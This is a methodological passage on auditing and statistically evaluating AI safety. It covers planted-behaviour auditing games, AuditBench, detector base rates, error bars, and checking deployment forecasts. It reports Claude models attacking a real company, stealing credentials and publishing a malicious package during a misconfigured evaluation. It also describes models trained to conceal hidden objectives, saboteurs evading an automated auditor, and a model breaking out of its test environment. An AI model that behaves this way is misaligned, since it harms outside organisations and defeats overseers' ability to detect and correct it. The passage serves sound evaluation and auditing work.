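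Seeded faults may also be easier to catch than real ones. Gwardys's quick checks, for example, found most of the seeded bugs but did not cover the places where most real bugs occurred. Faults copied from published audits, such as websites that change after release, make the seeded set more realistic.

### When the environment differed from its specification

In 2026, an error in setting up evaluations led to Claude models breaking into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model had to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional company's computers. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the exercises. The earliest of the three incidents happened in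 April, but neither company noticed until a review in July.

In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and instead attacked a real company with the same name. It took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public registry of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

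The fault also made the models' behaviour harder to interpret, because investigators had to separate the effects of the false prompt from those of the models' own tendencies. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to a harness and operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the prompt had misinformed the models. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded after further experiments that the models had also discounted evidence that the systems were real, and had been reckless.

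Anthropic's first search for affected runs also had a gap. It used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of runs that also had internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident, from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. The four known incidents tested the wider search, but finding all four is only modest evidence that it would catch a fifth.

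A short script could have caught the original fault by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment before each run, and starting the run only if the attempt failed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks outside evaluators to verify network isolation before every evaluation. They should also confirm that each challenge is solvable, because agents that can't reach their target often look elsewhere. And they should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies when a misconfigured network makes the statement false.

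### Models with planted behaviours

Scripts can test whether a harness records a violation, but not whether an audit would discover a tendency hidden in a model. Researchers test this with an *auditing game*, in which they train a behaviour into a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is.

Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward system and to conceal that objective, then asked four human teams to find it in a 2025 game. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). With four teams, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%. The same people also can't play again, because they know the answer.

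In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic had AI agents play the same game many times. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early ideas. To counter this, the developers combined the findings of many agents, which raised the rate to 42%. To win, the agents needed interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data. Because the developers also used this game to improve the agents, both rates may overstate how well they would do on an unfamiliar model.

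#### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They planted each behaviour by training some models on conversations that demonstrate it and others on documents that describe it. They then trained every model not to confess, some with examples of concealment alone and others with a penalty for confessing as well.

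An investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, talked to each model and then made ten guesses about the behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent had 16 runs per model with each set of tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues raw text; a second model writes many prompts | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's next message; a second model writes many prompts | 53.2% |
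| Agent chooses the start of the reply; a second model writes many prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Sparse autoencoders helped little on average. In one case, they raised detection of scepticism about AI regulation from 1 of 16 runs to 8, but two of the tools that use a second model raised it to 15. Results also depended on how well the agent used each tool. In two-thirds of the runs where plain text continuation was available, the agent never tried it.

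The success rate depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3% for models trained on documents and then on examples of concealment, but 22.2% for models trained on conversations and then penalised for confessing. On the second group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. The best tool found more than 80% of the behaviours planted through documents, so a researcher who tested it only on those models would have greatly overestimated how well it works.

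#### Including models without the behaviour

Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour and the investigator knows to look for one, so the success rates don't show how often the investigator would accuse a normal model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two that were not. A human auditor working with an automated one classified all five correctly within two hours. Random guessing would get all five right one time in 32.

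On its own, the automated auditor exposed only one saboteur. It had scored almost all the incriminating transcripts correctly, but its averages and final report obscured them. For example, if 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 9 out of 10 and the rest average 2, those 20 raise the overall average by less than 0.07. The human auditor succeeded by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. These saboteurs did not try to hide, and a model that recognised the test might have behaved better.

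### What a flag means

Suppose a detector flags 18 of 20 models with a planted behaviour and 5 of 100 clean ones. It catches 90% of the planted cases and has a false-alarm rate of 5%. If 1 model in 100 really has the behaviour, then among 10,000 models:

- 100 have the behaviour, and the detector flags 90 of them
- 9,900 are clean, and the detector flags 495 of them.

Only 90 of the 585 flags are correct, so a flagged model has about a 15% chance of having the behaviour, compared with about 0.1% for an unflagged model. A flag is a good reason to investigate a model but a poor reason to conclude that it is dangerous. If 1 model in 10 had the behaviour, 67% of flags would be correct.

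The test sets are small, so these figures are uncertain. The 95% interval for the false-alarm rate is about 1.6% to 11.3%, and across that range the chance that a flag is right falls from 36% to 7%. The interval for the catch rate is 68% to 99%, and across that range the chance rises only from 12% to 17%. The tester would therefore learn more about how likely a flag is to be right by testing additional clean models than by planting more behaviours.

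If a second detector with the same error rates also flagged the model, and its mistakes were independent of the first's, the chance would rise from 15% to 77%. Their mistakes would not be independent if both detectors reacted to an unusual writing style.

### Are planted behaviours easier to find?

The calculation assumes that the detector catches natural behaviours as often as planted ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this. It compared the activations of 33 models before and after training on a narrow subject. An agent with interpretability tools could identify the subject from the differences, even when the models were processing unrelated text. The paper concludes that these traces are artificially stronger than those left by realistic training, and recommends mixing as much unrelated data as possible into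 the training set.

Something similar happened in AuditBench when the investigator had the model that favours Anthropic researchers write users' messages. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The tool had revealed traces of the training data, but a behaviour with more diffuse origins might not leave such traces. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in medical models and found that auditors without access to a model's internals did better on models that more readily stated their bias (correlation 0.79). A natural bias that the model never states could be much harder to find.

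In one real case, Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of the recklessness seen in the cybersecurity incidents. The audits had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution, so they might also have missed the same behaviour if it had been deliberately planted in a model.

Auditing agents have also found natural behaviours. One of Anthropic's agents discovered a tendency in Claude Opus 4 that the company called a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. How often such methods find natural behaviours is unknown, because nobody knows how many they missed. Some planted behaviours may be harder to find than natural ones, since researchers train the models to conceal them.

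Testers can also create cases in which misconduct develops more naturally. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments with flaws that allowed cheating. It didn't show the model examples of wider misconduct, but in simulations the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Auditors could try to find that tendency without knowing how the model had been trained.

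Direct comparisons between natural and planted behaviours are still missing, so a tester should plant each behaviour in several ways and pay most attention to the lowest catch rate. If the detector above caught only 22% of natural cases, about the average for AuditBench's hardest models, 4% of its flags would be correct. A clean result would lower the chance that the model has the behaviour from 1% to only 0.8%.

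## Calculating the uncertainty of an evaluation result

A harness that passes every check will still produce a different violation rate with other questions, another grader or another training run. When evaluators report a margin of error, it usually covers only one or two of these sources of variation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones in two applications, one of them a safety benchmark.

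### Chance and lack of knowledge

Engineers separate two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatory* uncertainty is chance variation, such as the small differences in length between parts from one machine, which more measurement cannot remove. *Epistemic* uncertainty is lack of knowledge, such as not knowing which of two alloys a supplier used, which a single test could resolve. Roy and Oberkampf point out that the same quantity can fall under either kind, depending on the question. Uncertainty about length is aleatory if the question is about any part from the machine, but epistemic if it is about one particular part, whose length is fixed but not yet measured.

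*A Holistic Approach to Uncertainty Quantification with Application to Supersonic Nozzle Thrust* (Roy and Balch, 2012) shows how treating an unknown quantity as random can overstate a nozzle's thrust. The nozzle must produce at least 2,600 newtons with 95% confidence. Its supply pressure varies randomly by a known amount, but its effective exit radius could be anything from 16 to 20 millimetres because the state of the thin layer of gas along the wall is unknown. Roy and Balch tried 20 radii, with 100 random pressures for each. Depending on the radius, the thrust that the nozzle exceeds with 95% confidence lay between 2,647.6 and 2,714.4 newtons, and a careful engineer has to use the lower figure. When they treated all radii as equally likely, they got 2,688.8 newtons, about 40 too many. Subtracting the estimated grid-cell error of 37 newtons from the lower figure leaves a margin of only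 11 newtons above the requirement.

The equal-likelihood calculation is too optimistic because it lets favourable radii make up for unfavourable ones. If the worst radius is the true one, it applies on every run.

Grader error behaves the same way. Suppose an evaluation reports a violation rate of 10%, with a 95% interval from chance alone of 6.6% to 13.4%. The grader never raises a false alarm, but it catches an unknown share of violations, somewhere between 70% and 95%. Dividing the interval by 0.95 gives 6.9% to 14.1%, and dividing it by 0.70 gives 9.4% to 19.2%. The evaluator should report the whole range, 6.9% to 19.2%. Treating every catch rate as equally likely would narrow this to roughly 8% to 17%. A company that requires an upper limit below 18% would then release the model, although the evidence is compatible with a violation rate of 19%.

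Bayesian statisticians assign probabilities to unknown constants, as degrees of belief. This is reasonable when evidence supports those probabilities, for instance if hand-labelled transcripts make a catch rate of 90% much more plausible than 70%. Nested calculations can require a lot of computation for large engineering systems, as *Unified Framework for Hybrid Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty Propagation* (2025) notes. For grader error the extra computation is negligible, because the evaluator reuses the answers already collected.

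### What makes a score uncertain

An evaluation score has at least five sources of uncertainty. The *scaffold* in the table is the set of tools and instructions that lets a model work as an agent.

| Source | Kind | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | Chance, if they are a random sample of possible questions | Spread of scores between questions |
| Sampled answers | Chance | Several answers to each question |
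| Grader error | Mostly lack of knowledge | Hand-labelled transcripts, several graders |
| Prompt and scaffold | Lack of knowledge about the set-up people will use | Equivalent prompts, several scaffolds |
| Training run | Chance | Training again with other seeds |

The claim being made determines which sources of uncertainty belong in the interval. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, the score on exactly the questions in the test, from *generalised accuracy*, the score over all similar questions. The choice of questions adds uncertainty only to generalised accuracy. Safety evaluators nearly always want generalised accuracy, because a deployed agent will face situations beyond the 97 scenarios in the rule-breaking experiment.

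Many published intervals account only for the variation between reruns of the same questions. On the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, the published intervals do not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. When Messing added the variation between tasks and between scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

### Several answers to the same question

The statistical method now common for language model evaluations comes from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). It treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions and applies formulas that social scientists had long used for surveys.

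Suppose a test has 200 questions, the model answers each five times, and 10% of the 1,000 answers contain a violation. Treating all the answers as independent gives a standard error of

√(0.1 × 0.9/1,000) = 0.0095.

But answers to the same question tend to agree, because some questions provoke violations and others don't. If the correlation between two answers to the same question is ρ and there are K answers per question, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + ρ(K − 1). Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, trace this *design effect* to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. With a correlation of 0.6, the factor is 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.4, and the *clustered* standard error is

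0.0095 × √3.4 = 0.0175.

The 1,000 answers contain about as much information as 294 independent ones. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 6.6% to 13.4%. Treating all 1,000 answers as independent would give 8.1% to 11.9%. Evaluators can calculate the standard error without estimating ρ. If every question has the same number of answers, they can average the answers to each question, take the standard deviation of the 200 averages and divide it by √200.

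The same formula shows how best to spend a budget.

| Questions | Answers to each | Total answers | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 2.12 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 1.75 |
| 200 | 100 | 20,000 | 1.65 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.95 |

Repeating answers can never bring the standard error below 1.64 points here, because the choice of 200 questions remains.

Questions can also form clusters. In DROP, a reading test, many questions share a passage, and Miller found a clustered standard error 3.05 times the naive one. For MGSM, which contains the same mathematics problems in several languages, the ratio was 1.88. The 97 scenarios of the rule-breaking experiment are spread across seven organisations. For a model that breaks a rule in 32% of the scenarios, the naive standard error is 4.7 percentage points. If outcomes within an organisation had a correlation of just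 0.1, the standard error would be about 7.2 points. That figure would also be unreliable, because estimates of clustered errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters, and Didenko and colleagues cite a usual minimum of about 50.

Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce variation between answers. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every other becomes 0. This removes the variation between answers to the same question, but it triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, and resampling cannot reduce that variance. Lowering the temperature may also change the model's behaviour.

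### Comparing models question by question

Evaluators often care more about the difference between two scores than about either score alone, for example when testing whether fine-tuning on bad medical advice made a model less honest. If the original and fine-tuned models answer the same questions, comparing only their total scores ignores how their scores differ on each question.

Suppose model A lies on 60 of 200 questions and model B lies on 48 of the same questions. If we treat the results as separate samples, the rates of 30% and 24% differ by 6 points with a standard error of 4.4 points, so the 95% interval runs from −2.7 to 14.7 points. Pairing the results by question removes the variation in difficulty that the two models share. If both models lied on 40 of the questions, only A lied on 20 and only B lied on eight, then the difference is +1 on 20 questions, −1 on eight and 0 on the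 other 172. The mean difference is still 6 points, but its variance across questions is 28/200 − 0.06² = 0.136, so the standard error is √(0.136/200), or 2.6 points. The 95% interval now runs from 0.9 to 11.1 points, which excludes zero.

Pairing also makes repeated answers much more useful. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared over 100,000 pairs of models and found that, with pairing, variation between a model's repeated answers usually exceeded variation due to the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, the smallest difference a tester could establish fell from 11 points to 8 with either pairing or averaging repeated answers alone, and to 2–4 with both.

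The next table applies this to the example with a violation rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.6. It assumes that two models have about the same rate and that their rates on individual questions have a correlation of 0.9. The last column uses Miller's formula for the number of questions needed to detect a true difference of 3 percentage points 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

| Comparison | Standard error with 200 questions (points) | Questions needed |
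|---|---|---|
| Separate, one answer each | 3.0 | 1,570 |
| Separate, five answers each | 2.5 | 1,067 |
| Paired, one answer each | 2.0 | 722 |
| Paired, five answers each | 1.1 | 220 |

Wang's data all come from tests of correctness, so the balance may be different for tests of honesty or rule-breaking. An evaluator can check this by collecting a few answers to each question. Using the individual answers estimates the noise much more precisely than rerunning the whole test and looking at the spread of the total scores. In Wang's example with 100 questions and five runs, it made the variance of the noise estimate about 500 times smaller.

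Comparing many models can also produce false positives. Nine models form 36 pairs, and if all nine were equally good, about two pairs would still differ "significantly" at the 5% level. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free Python library that corrects for this. The library takes a table of scores for individual questions and computes paired tests, clustered intervals and the required number of questions. Chandrahas verified its routines against independent reference implementations and, for small samples, against an enumeration of all possible outcomes.

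As a demonstration, Chandrahas reanalysed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correction. These gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, each slightly over two standard errors, so each would have been significant if tested alone. A paired test might have confirmed some of the three, but it was impossible because only total scores were public.

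### Small tests and rare events

The interval of 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using this interval for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. With smaller samples, the interval can include impossible negative rates. For two violations in 50 trials, it runs from −1.4% to 9.4%.

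They recommend a Bayesian interval or the *Wilson interval*,

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96. For two violations in 50 trials, it runs from 1.1% to 13.5%. Miller's formulas are still adequate for large tests, but Bowyer and colleagues see no reason to prefer them there either, since the alternatives do no worse and cost almost nothing to compute.

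With no violations at all, the usual standard error is zero, which would mean that the model is certainly safe. A better method is to ask which rates would make a clean result surprising. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% for 300 trials gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%.

If 300 trials produce no violations, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 1%. (Software that computes a two-sided interval will report about 1.2%.) For small rates, the bound after n trials without a violation is close to 3/n, so ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such trials. If one violation occurs, it takes about 47,000 trials. The effort may be worthwhile, because an agent that handles a million payments a day and breaks a rule once in 10,000 payments would break it 100 times a day.

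These numbers are correct only if the trials are independent and the grader is perfect. If the 300 trials were five answers to each of 60 questions, and the model always behaved the same way on the same question, there would be only 60 independent trials and the bound would be 4.9%. If the grader caught only 70% of violations, the requirement would rise from 30,000 clean trials to about 43,000.

#### Hierarchical models

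When answers cluster within questions or questions within topics, an evaluator can fit a *hierarchical model*, which estimates the variation at every level at once. A simple version sets the log-odds of a correct answer to a + b, where a is the language model's ability and b is the question's easiness. It assumes that the values of b follow a bell curve, and estimates the curve's width from the data. Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered questions and found that, of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian model of this general kind gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size.

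Keller and colleagues fitted hierarchical models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises their work, the intervals for generalised accuracy were narrower than those from simple averages but required more assumptions. The language models scored about 83% on both word problems about tables and judgements of logical validity. The fits showed that, on the table problems, the language models were more consistent when answering the same question again, but their performance varied more from one question to another. Repeating answers would therefore reduce the uncertainty more on the logic test, and adding questions would reduce it more on the table problems.

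### Variation between training seeds

None of these formulas accounts for variation between training runs. They treat each answer as a separate draw, but a training seed affects the answers to all questions at once. Wang notes that question-level results therefore can't be used to estimate how much training the model again would change its score.

Whether variation between training seeds matters depends on the claim. A company deciding whether to release a finished model has one set of weights and doesn't need to know how other seeds would have turned out. But a researcher who claims that training on bad medical advice makes models dishonest is making a claim about a training recipe, and a single run of each recipe can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the random seed.

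Suppose the honesty scores of two fine-tuned models differ by 5 points, with a paired standard error of 1.1. The two models almost certainly differ. But if scores vary between training seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two single runs has an additional standard deviation of 3√2, or 4.2 points. The combined standard error is then 4.4, so the 5-point gap is weak evidence that the training recipes differ. With ten seeds for each recipe, the seeds contribute 3 × √(2/10) = 1.3 points and the combined standard error falls to about 1.7, so a 5-point gap would be convincing.

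The size of the seed effect varies between tests. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. On a test called nq, significant differences were more common than chance would explain, and on HellaSwag they were less common. Seeds also dominated some of the interpretability scores that Chanin measured. An experimenter therefore has to measure the effect for the particular recipe and score.

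#### Fine-tuning runs and frontier runs

Repeating the training with different seeds is feasible for the honesty experiment. If fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model takes two hours, ten seeds for each of two recipes take 40 hours on one machine. By contrast, five runs like BLOOM-176B's would have occupied its 384 GPUs for almost a year and a half. Leading developers now train with far more computing power and can generally do only one full run.

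A developer that has trained a model only once can still make precise claims about that model. It can also repeat the late stages of training, which take less compute, from the same base model. The spread between the repeats shows how much variation those stages contribute, but it leaves out the effect of the original run's seed. Smaller models trained with many seeds can suggest how large that effect is, if the developer assumes that seeds matter about as much at full size. A statement such as "this recipe produces honest models" needs that assumption, and the developer should say so.

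Evaluating successive checkpoints doesn't replace training with new seeds. Wang describes two runs from the same starting checkpoint. Their scores on a programming test differed by 1.7 standard errors, and averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors. The averaging made it much clearer that the two runs differed, but the five checkpoints in each run shared a training history.

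### How much each source contributes

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that when the grader is a language model, it is often the largest source of uncertainty. Messing analysed 141 responses from four models to prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate, with three language models as graders. Differences in the graders' overall strictness made up 43.8% of the variance of the average score. Disagreements over particular responses added 16.7%, and differences between responses within a hazard category added another 20.8%. Rewording the prompt accounted for less than 0.5% by itself, but its effect differed between graders, which added 12.4%.

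*CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes even more of the variance in scores to the graders' strictness, over 94% on a chat benchmark in its default set-up. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), a study of graders in several languages, the choice of grader explained about seven times as much of the variance as the prompting strategy. The grader's share was 43.8% for summaries but only 0.6% for translations. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, which has an answer key and so needs no grader, the questions accounted for about 80% of the variance.

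Some of these studies appear to disagree because they measure different things. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that noise between repeated gradings of the same item made up 44.7% of the variance in a grader's individual scores. Messing found that noise between repetitions contributed less than 0.5% of the variance in an average over many scores, where random errors largely cancel. A grader's strictness doesn't cancel, because it affects every response.

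Collecting more data can make a reported interval less reliable when a single grader scores all of it, because the interval narrows around that grader's results. In simulations with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers, Messing scored the matches with one grader and one prompt. The usual 95% interval covered the average over all graders and prompts reasonably often with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000.

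### Deciding where to spend effort

*Sensitivity analysis* means varying the inputs to a calculation to see which change the result most. Roy and Balch did this before their main calculation and found that only two of the nozzle's uncertain inputs, the supply pressure and the wall layer, needed detailed treatment. An evaluator can do the same in a small pilot by changing the grader, the wording, the scaffold and the sampling settings.

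Suppose the pilot finds that graders' average verdicts differ with a standard deviation of 3 points. In the test with 200 questions and five answers each, the questions and answers contribute a standard error of 1.75 points, so the total with one grader is √(1.75² + 3²) = 3.5 points. Doubling the number of questions reduces the total only to 3.2 points, while averaging three graders reduces it to 2.5. In Messing's projections for AILuminate, using three graders and three prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A design with five prompts and eight repetitions cost 120 times as much and reduced the error by only another 5%.

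Averaging the graders' scores can't remove a mistake that all the graders share, so the evaluator still needs hand-labelled transcripts and should report the remaining grader error as a range.

Changing one input at a time can also miss effects that depend on how inputs are combined. Suppose grader A reports a rate of 8% with one wording and 12% with another, while grader B reports 12% and 8%. Each grader and each wording averages 10%, yet every combination is 2 points off. In a real example from *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), replacing a detailed scoring form with a one-sentence instruction lowered one grader's agreement with the right answers by 4.8–6.5 points, while changing the grader's temperature changed it by at most 0.6 points. With another grader and another model under test, the effect differed in size, and on hard queries it could even reverse. A pilot should therefore try all combinations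 of the inputs that seem to matter.

A large effect may also reveal a fault rather than an uncertainty. One of Messing's five prompts for MMLU left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off before giving an answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share of the variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. Messing excluded that prompt because it no longer posed the same task.

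### What the interval leaves out

Even an interval that includes all five sources describes only the test as built. Messing gives the example of a toxicity benchmark with no coded hate speech, which would produce precise but incomplete estimates. Similarly, if every scenario in a rule-breaking test involves a written rule, the violation rate doesn't measure violations of rules that employees know but nobody has written down. Ten times as many scenarios of the same kind would make the interval about a third as wide, but ignoring every unwritten rule still wouldn't change an agent's score.

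## Checking whether test results predict behaviour in use

A company that lets an agent handle its payments needs to know how often the agent will break rules when working with the company's own invoices, tools and staff, but a test measures this only in invented scenarios. Engineers have the same problem when they use a simulation to predict something nobody has measured.

### How engineers validate a simulation

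Engineers decide on the intended use and the required accuracy before they see the results, because afterwards it is easy to find reasons why the agreement is good enough. Jakeman and colleagues suggest that a forecast of sea-level rise by 2100 might need a precision of 1% of its mean value, and that aircraft design may need much higher precision.

Engineers collect separate measurements for calibration and validation. With a complicated system, they work up from the parts to the whole. For a jet engine, they might compare the predicted and measured stiffness of a metal sample, then the vibration of one blade, and then the behaviour of a complete engine on a test stand. If they tested only the complete engine, two errors could cancel out and nobody would notice until conditions changed.

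Jakeman and colleagues distinguish four *domains*, or sets of conditions such as ocean temperature, the shape of the land and the length of time. The table lists their domains for the Greenland glacier, with an equivalent for the rule-breaking experiment.

| Domain | Glacier | Rule-breaking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Simple cases with known solutions | Scripts that obey or break a rule |
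| Calibration | Speed of the ice surface in steady conditions | Records from a few real departments, used to adjust the harness |
| Validation | Movement of the grounding line over the last decade | Violations in other departments, under supervision |
| Application | Change in the glacier's mass by 2100 | Violations by unsupervised agents at work |

The grounding line is where the ice leaves the bedrock and begins to float. From top to bottom, the processes get more complicated and the data get scarcer. People model the glacier's mass in 2100 because they can't measure it now.

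A model can agree well with measurements in one domain and still contain an error that matters in another. Suppose engineers tune the friction under a glacier until the model matches today's surface speeds. If the model also underestimates how fast warm water melts the front of the glacier, the tuning will compensate by setting the friction too low. The forecast will then go wrong as the ocean warms, because the friction stays fixed while the melting changes.

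### Kennedy and O'Hagan's model

In 2001 the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed treating the difference between a simulator and reality as an unknown in its own right. They wrote a measurement z as

z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε.

Here x stands for the conditions, θ for an unknown input such as the friction, and η for the simulator's output. The *discrepancy* δ is the simulator's error, and ε is measurement noise.

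O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, uses the example of a machine that turns effort x into work. The simulator calculates work as βx. The true value of β is 0.65, but friction reduces the work to 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). A straight line fitted to efforts between 0.1 and 4, with no allowance for this discrepancy, has a slope that settles at 0.565 as measurements are added. Extra data therefore narrowed the uncertainty around a wrong value. With 11 measurements, the estimate was 0.562 with a standard deviation of 0.029, so the true value was three standard deviations away. With 91 measurements, it was 0.571 with a standard deviation of 0.012, and the true value was more than six standard deviations away.

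The fitted line still predicts well in the tested range. At an effort of 4, it predicts 2.26 and the actual value is 2.17, an error of 4%. At an effort of 6, it predicts 3.39 and the actual value is 3.00, an error of 13%.

Including δ improves predictions within the range of the data, but the measurements determine only the sum of η and δ. At an effort of 4, a slope of 0.65 with a discrepancy of −0.43 fits exactly as well as a slope of 0.45 with a discrepancy of +0.37. Beyond the data, δ returns towards zero in the usual statistical model. If it has reached zero by an effort of 6, the two versions predict 3.90 and 2.70. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (Tuo and Wu, 2017) similarly describes the approach as unstable for estimating θ but more robust for predicting the physical response.

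To extrapolate, an analyst therefore has to know something about the discrepancy beyond what the data show. For the machine, the analyst might know that friction causes no loss at zero effort and a growing loss as effort rises. In *Learning about Physical Parameters*, Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) recovered the true slope only when they made realistic assumptions about the discrepancy.

Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, replace some of that knowledge with structure. They split the discrepancy into a part that would remain even with the true θ, a part caused by using the wrong θ, and a remainder. They accurately predicted how mirrors for chip-making would respond at temperatures far above those in their data. But to separate the parts, the analyst has to fix the average of the first part over some region in advance, and the default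 is zero. For O'Hagan's machine, that default would mean assuming that friction has no effect on average in that region.

#### A discrepancy between a test and a workplace

For a safety evaluation, the violation rate in the test replaces the simulator's output, and x covers the tools, the kind of rule, the length of the task and the sums of money involved. Suppose the harness gives a violation rate of 10% and a supervised trial in the invoice department gives 16%. Adding the same six percentage points to the harness's result for travel claims would work only if the cause of the gap is also present there. If the gap comes from a tool with confusing error messages that is used for real invoices but not for travel claims, the correction has no basis. Applying the correction to next year's model depends on the same condition.

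### Whether a benchmark measures what it names

"Honesty" and "safety" need a definition before anyone can measure them, unlike a physical quantity such as a glacier's speed. *Construct validity* is how well a score supports claims about the thing a test is named after. Psychologists developed the idea for tests of qualities such as personality.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks, nearly all with results from before 2025. About 78% of the articles defined what they meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31% of the articles compared their results with a more realistic setting. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53% offered any evidence of construct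 validity. These percentages are approximate because the 29 reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them coded the same article (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

The review also gives an example of how a convenient source of questions can distort a test. Competitors in the AIME mathematics contest can't use calculators, so its problems have numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on them would not predict how it handles larger numbers.

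*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) proposes checking the correlations between benchmarks. Scores on tests of the same quality should rise and fall together across models (*convergent validity*), and they should correlate less with scores for other qualities (*discriminant validity*). A rule-breaking test that gives idle agents the best scores would fail the second check, because it partly measures how little work an agent does. But two benchmarks can agree perfectly and share the same unrealistic features, so researchers also need to observe behaviour in use to find out whether a score predicts it.

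### Forecasts checked after release

OpenAI has checked whether test results predict behaviour in use for several of its GPT-5 models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations from users who allowed it, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The unreleased model then wrote the next reply. Automatic graders counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies to forecast how often each would occur after release. Once the model was released, the same graders checked its conversations with users. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

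The main comparison was with *Challenging Prompts*, a set of conversations that OpenAI had collected because they made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the actual rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those cases, while Challenging Prompts did so in seven, about the number expected by chance.

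Williams and colleagues also corrected the Challenging Prompts estimates for a learned discrepancy. For each category of content, they fitted the relationship between earlier models' test scores and actual rates, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate from its score. Replaying conversations still gave the better estimate in six of nine categories.

The assumption that nothing would change was a harder baseline to beat. For GPT-5.4, replaying conversations was more accurate than this baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but no better overall. Replaying was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but nobody knows beforehand which categories will change that much.

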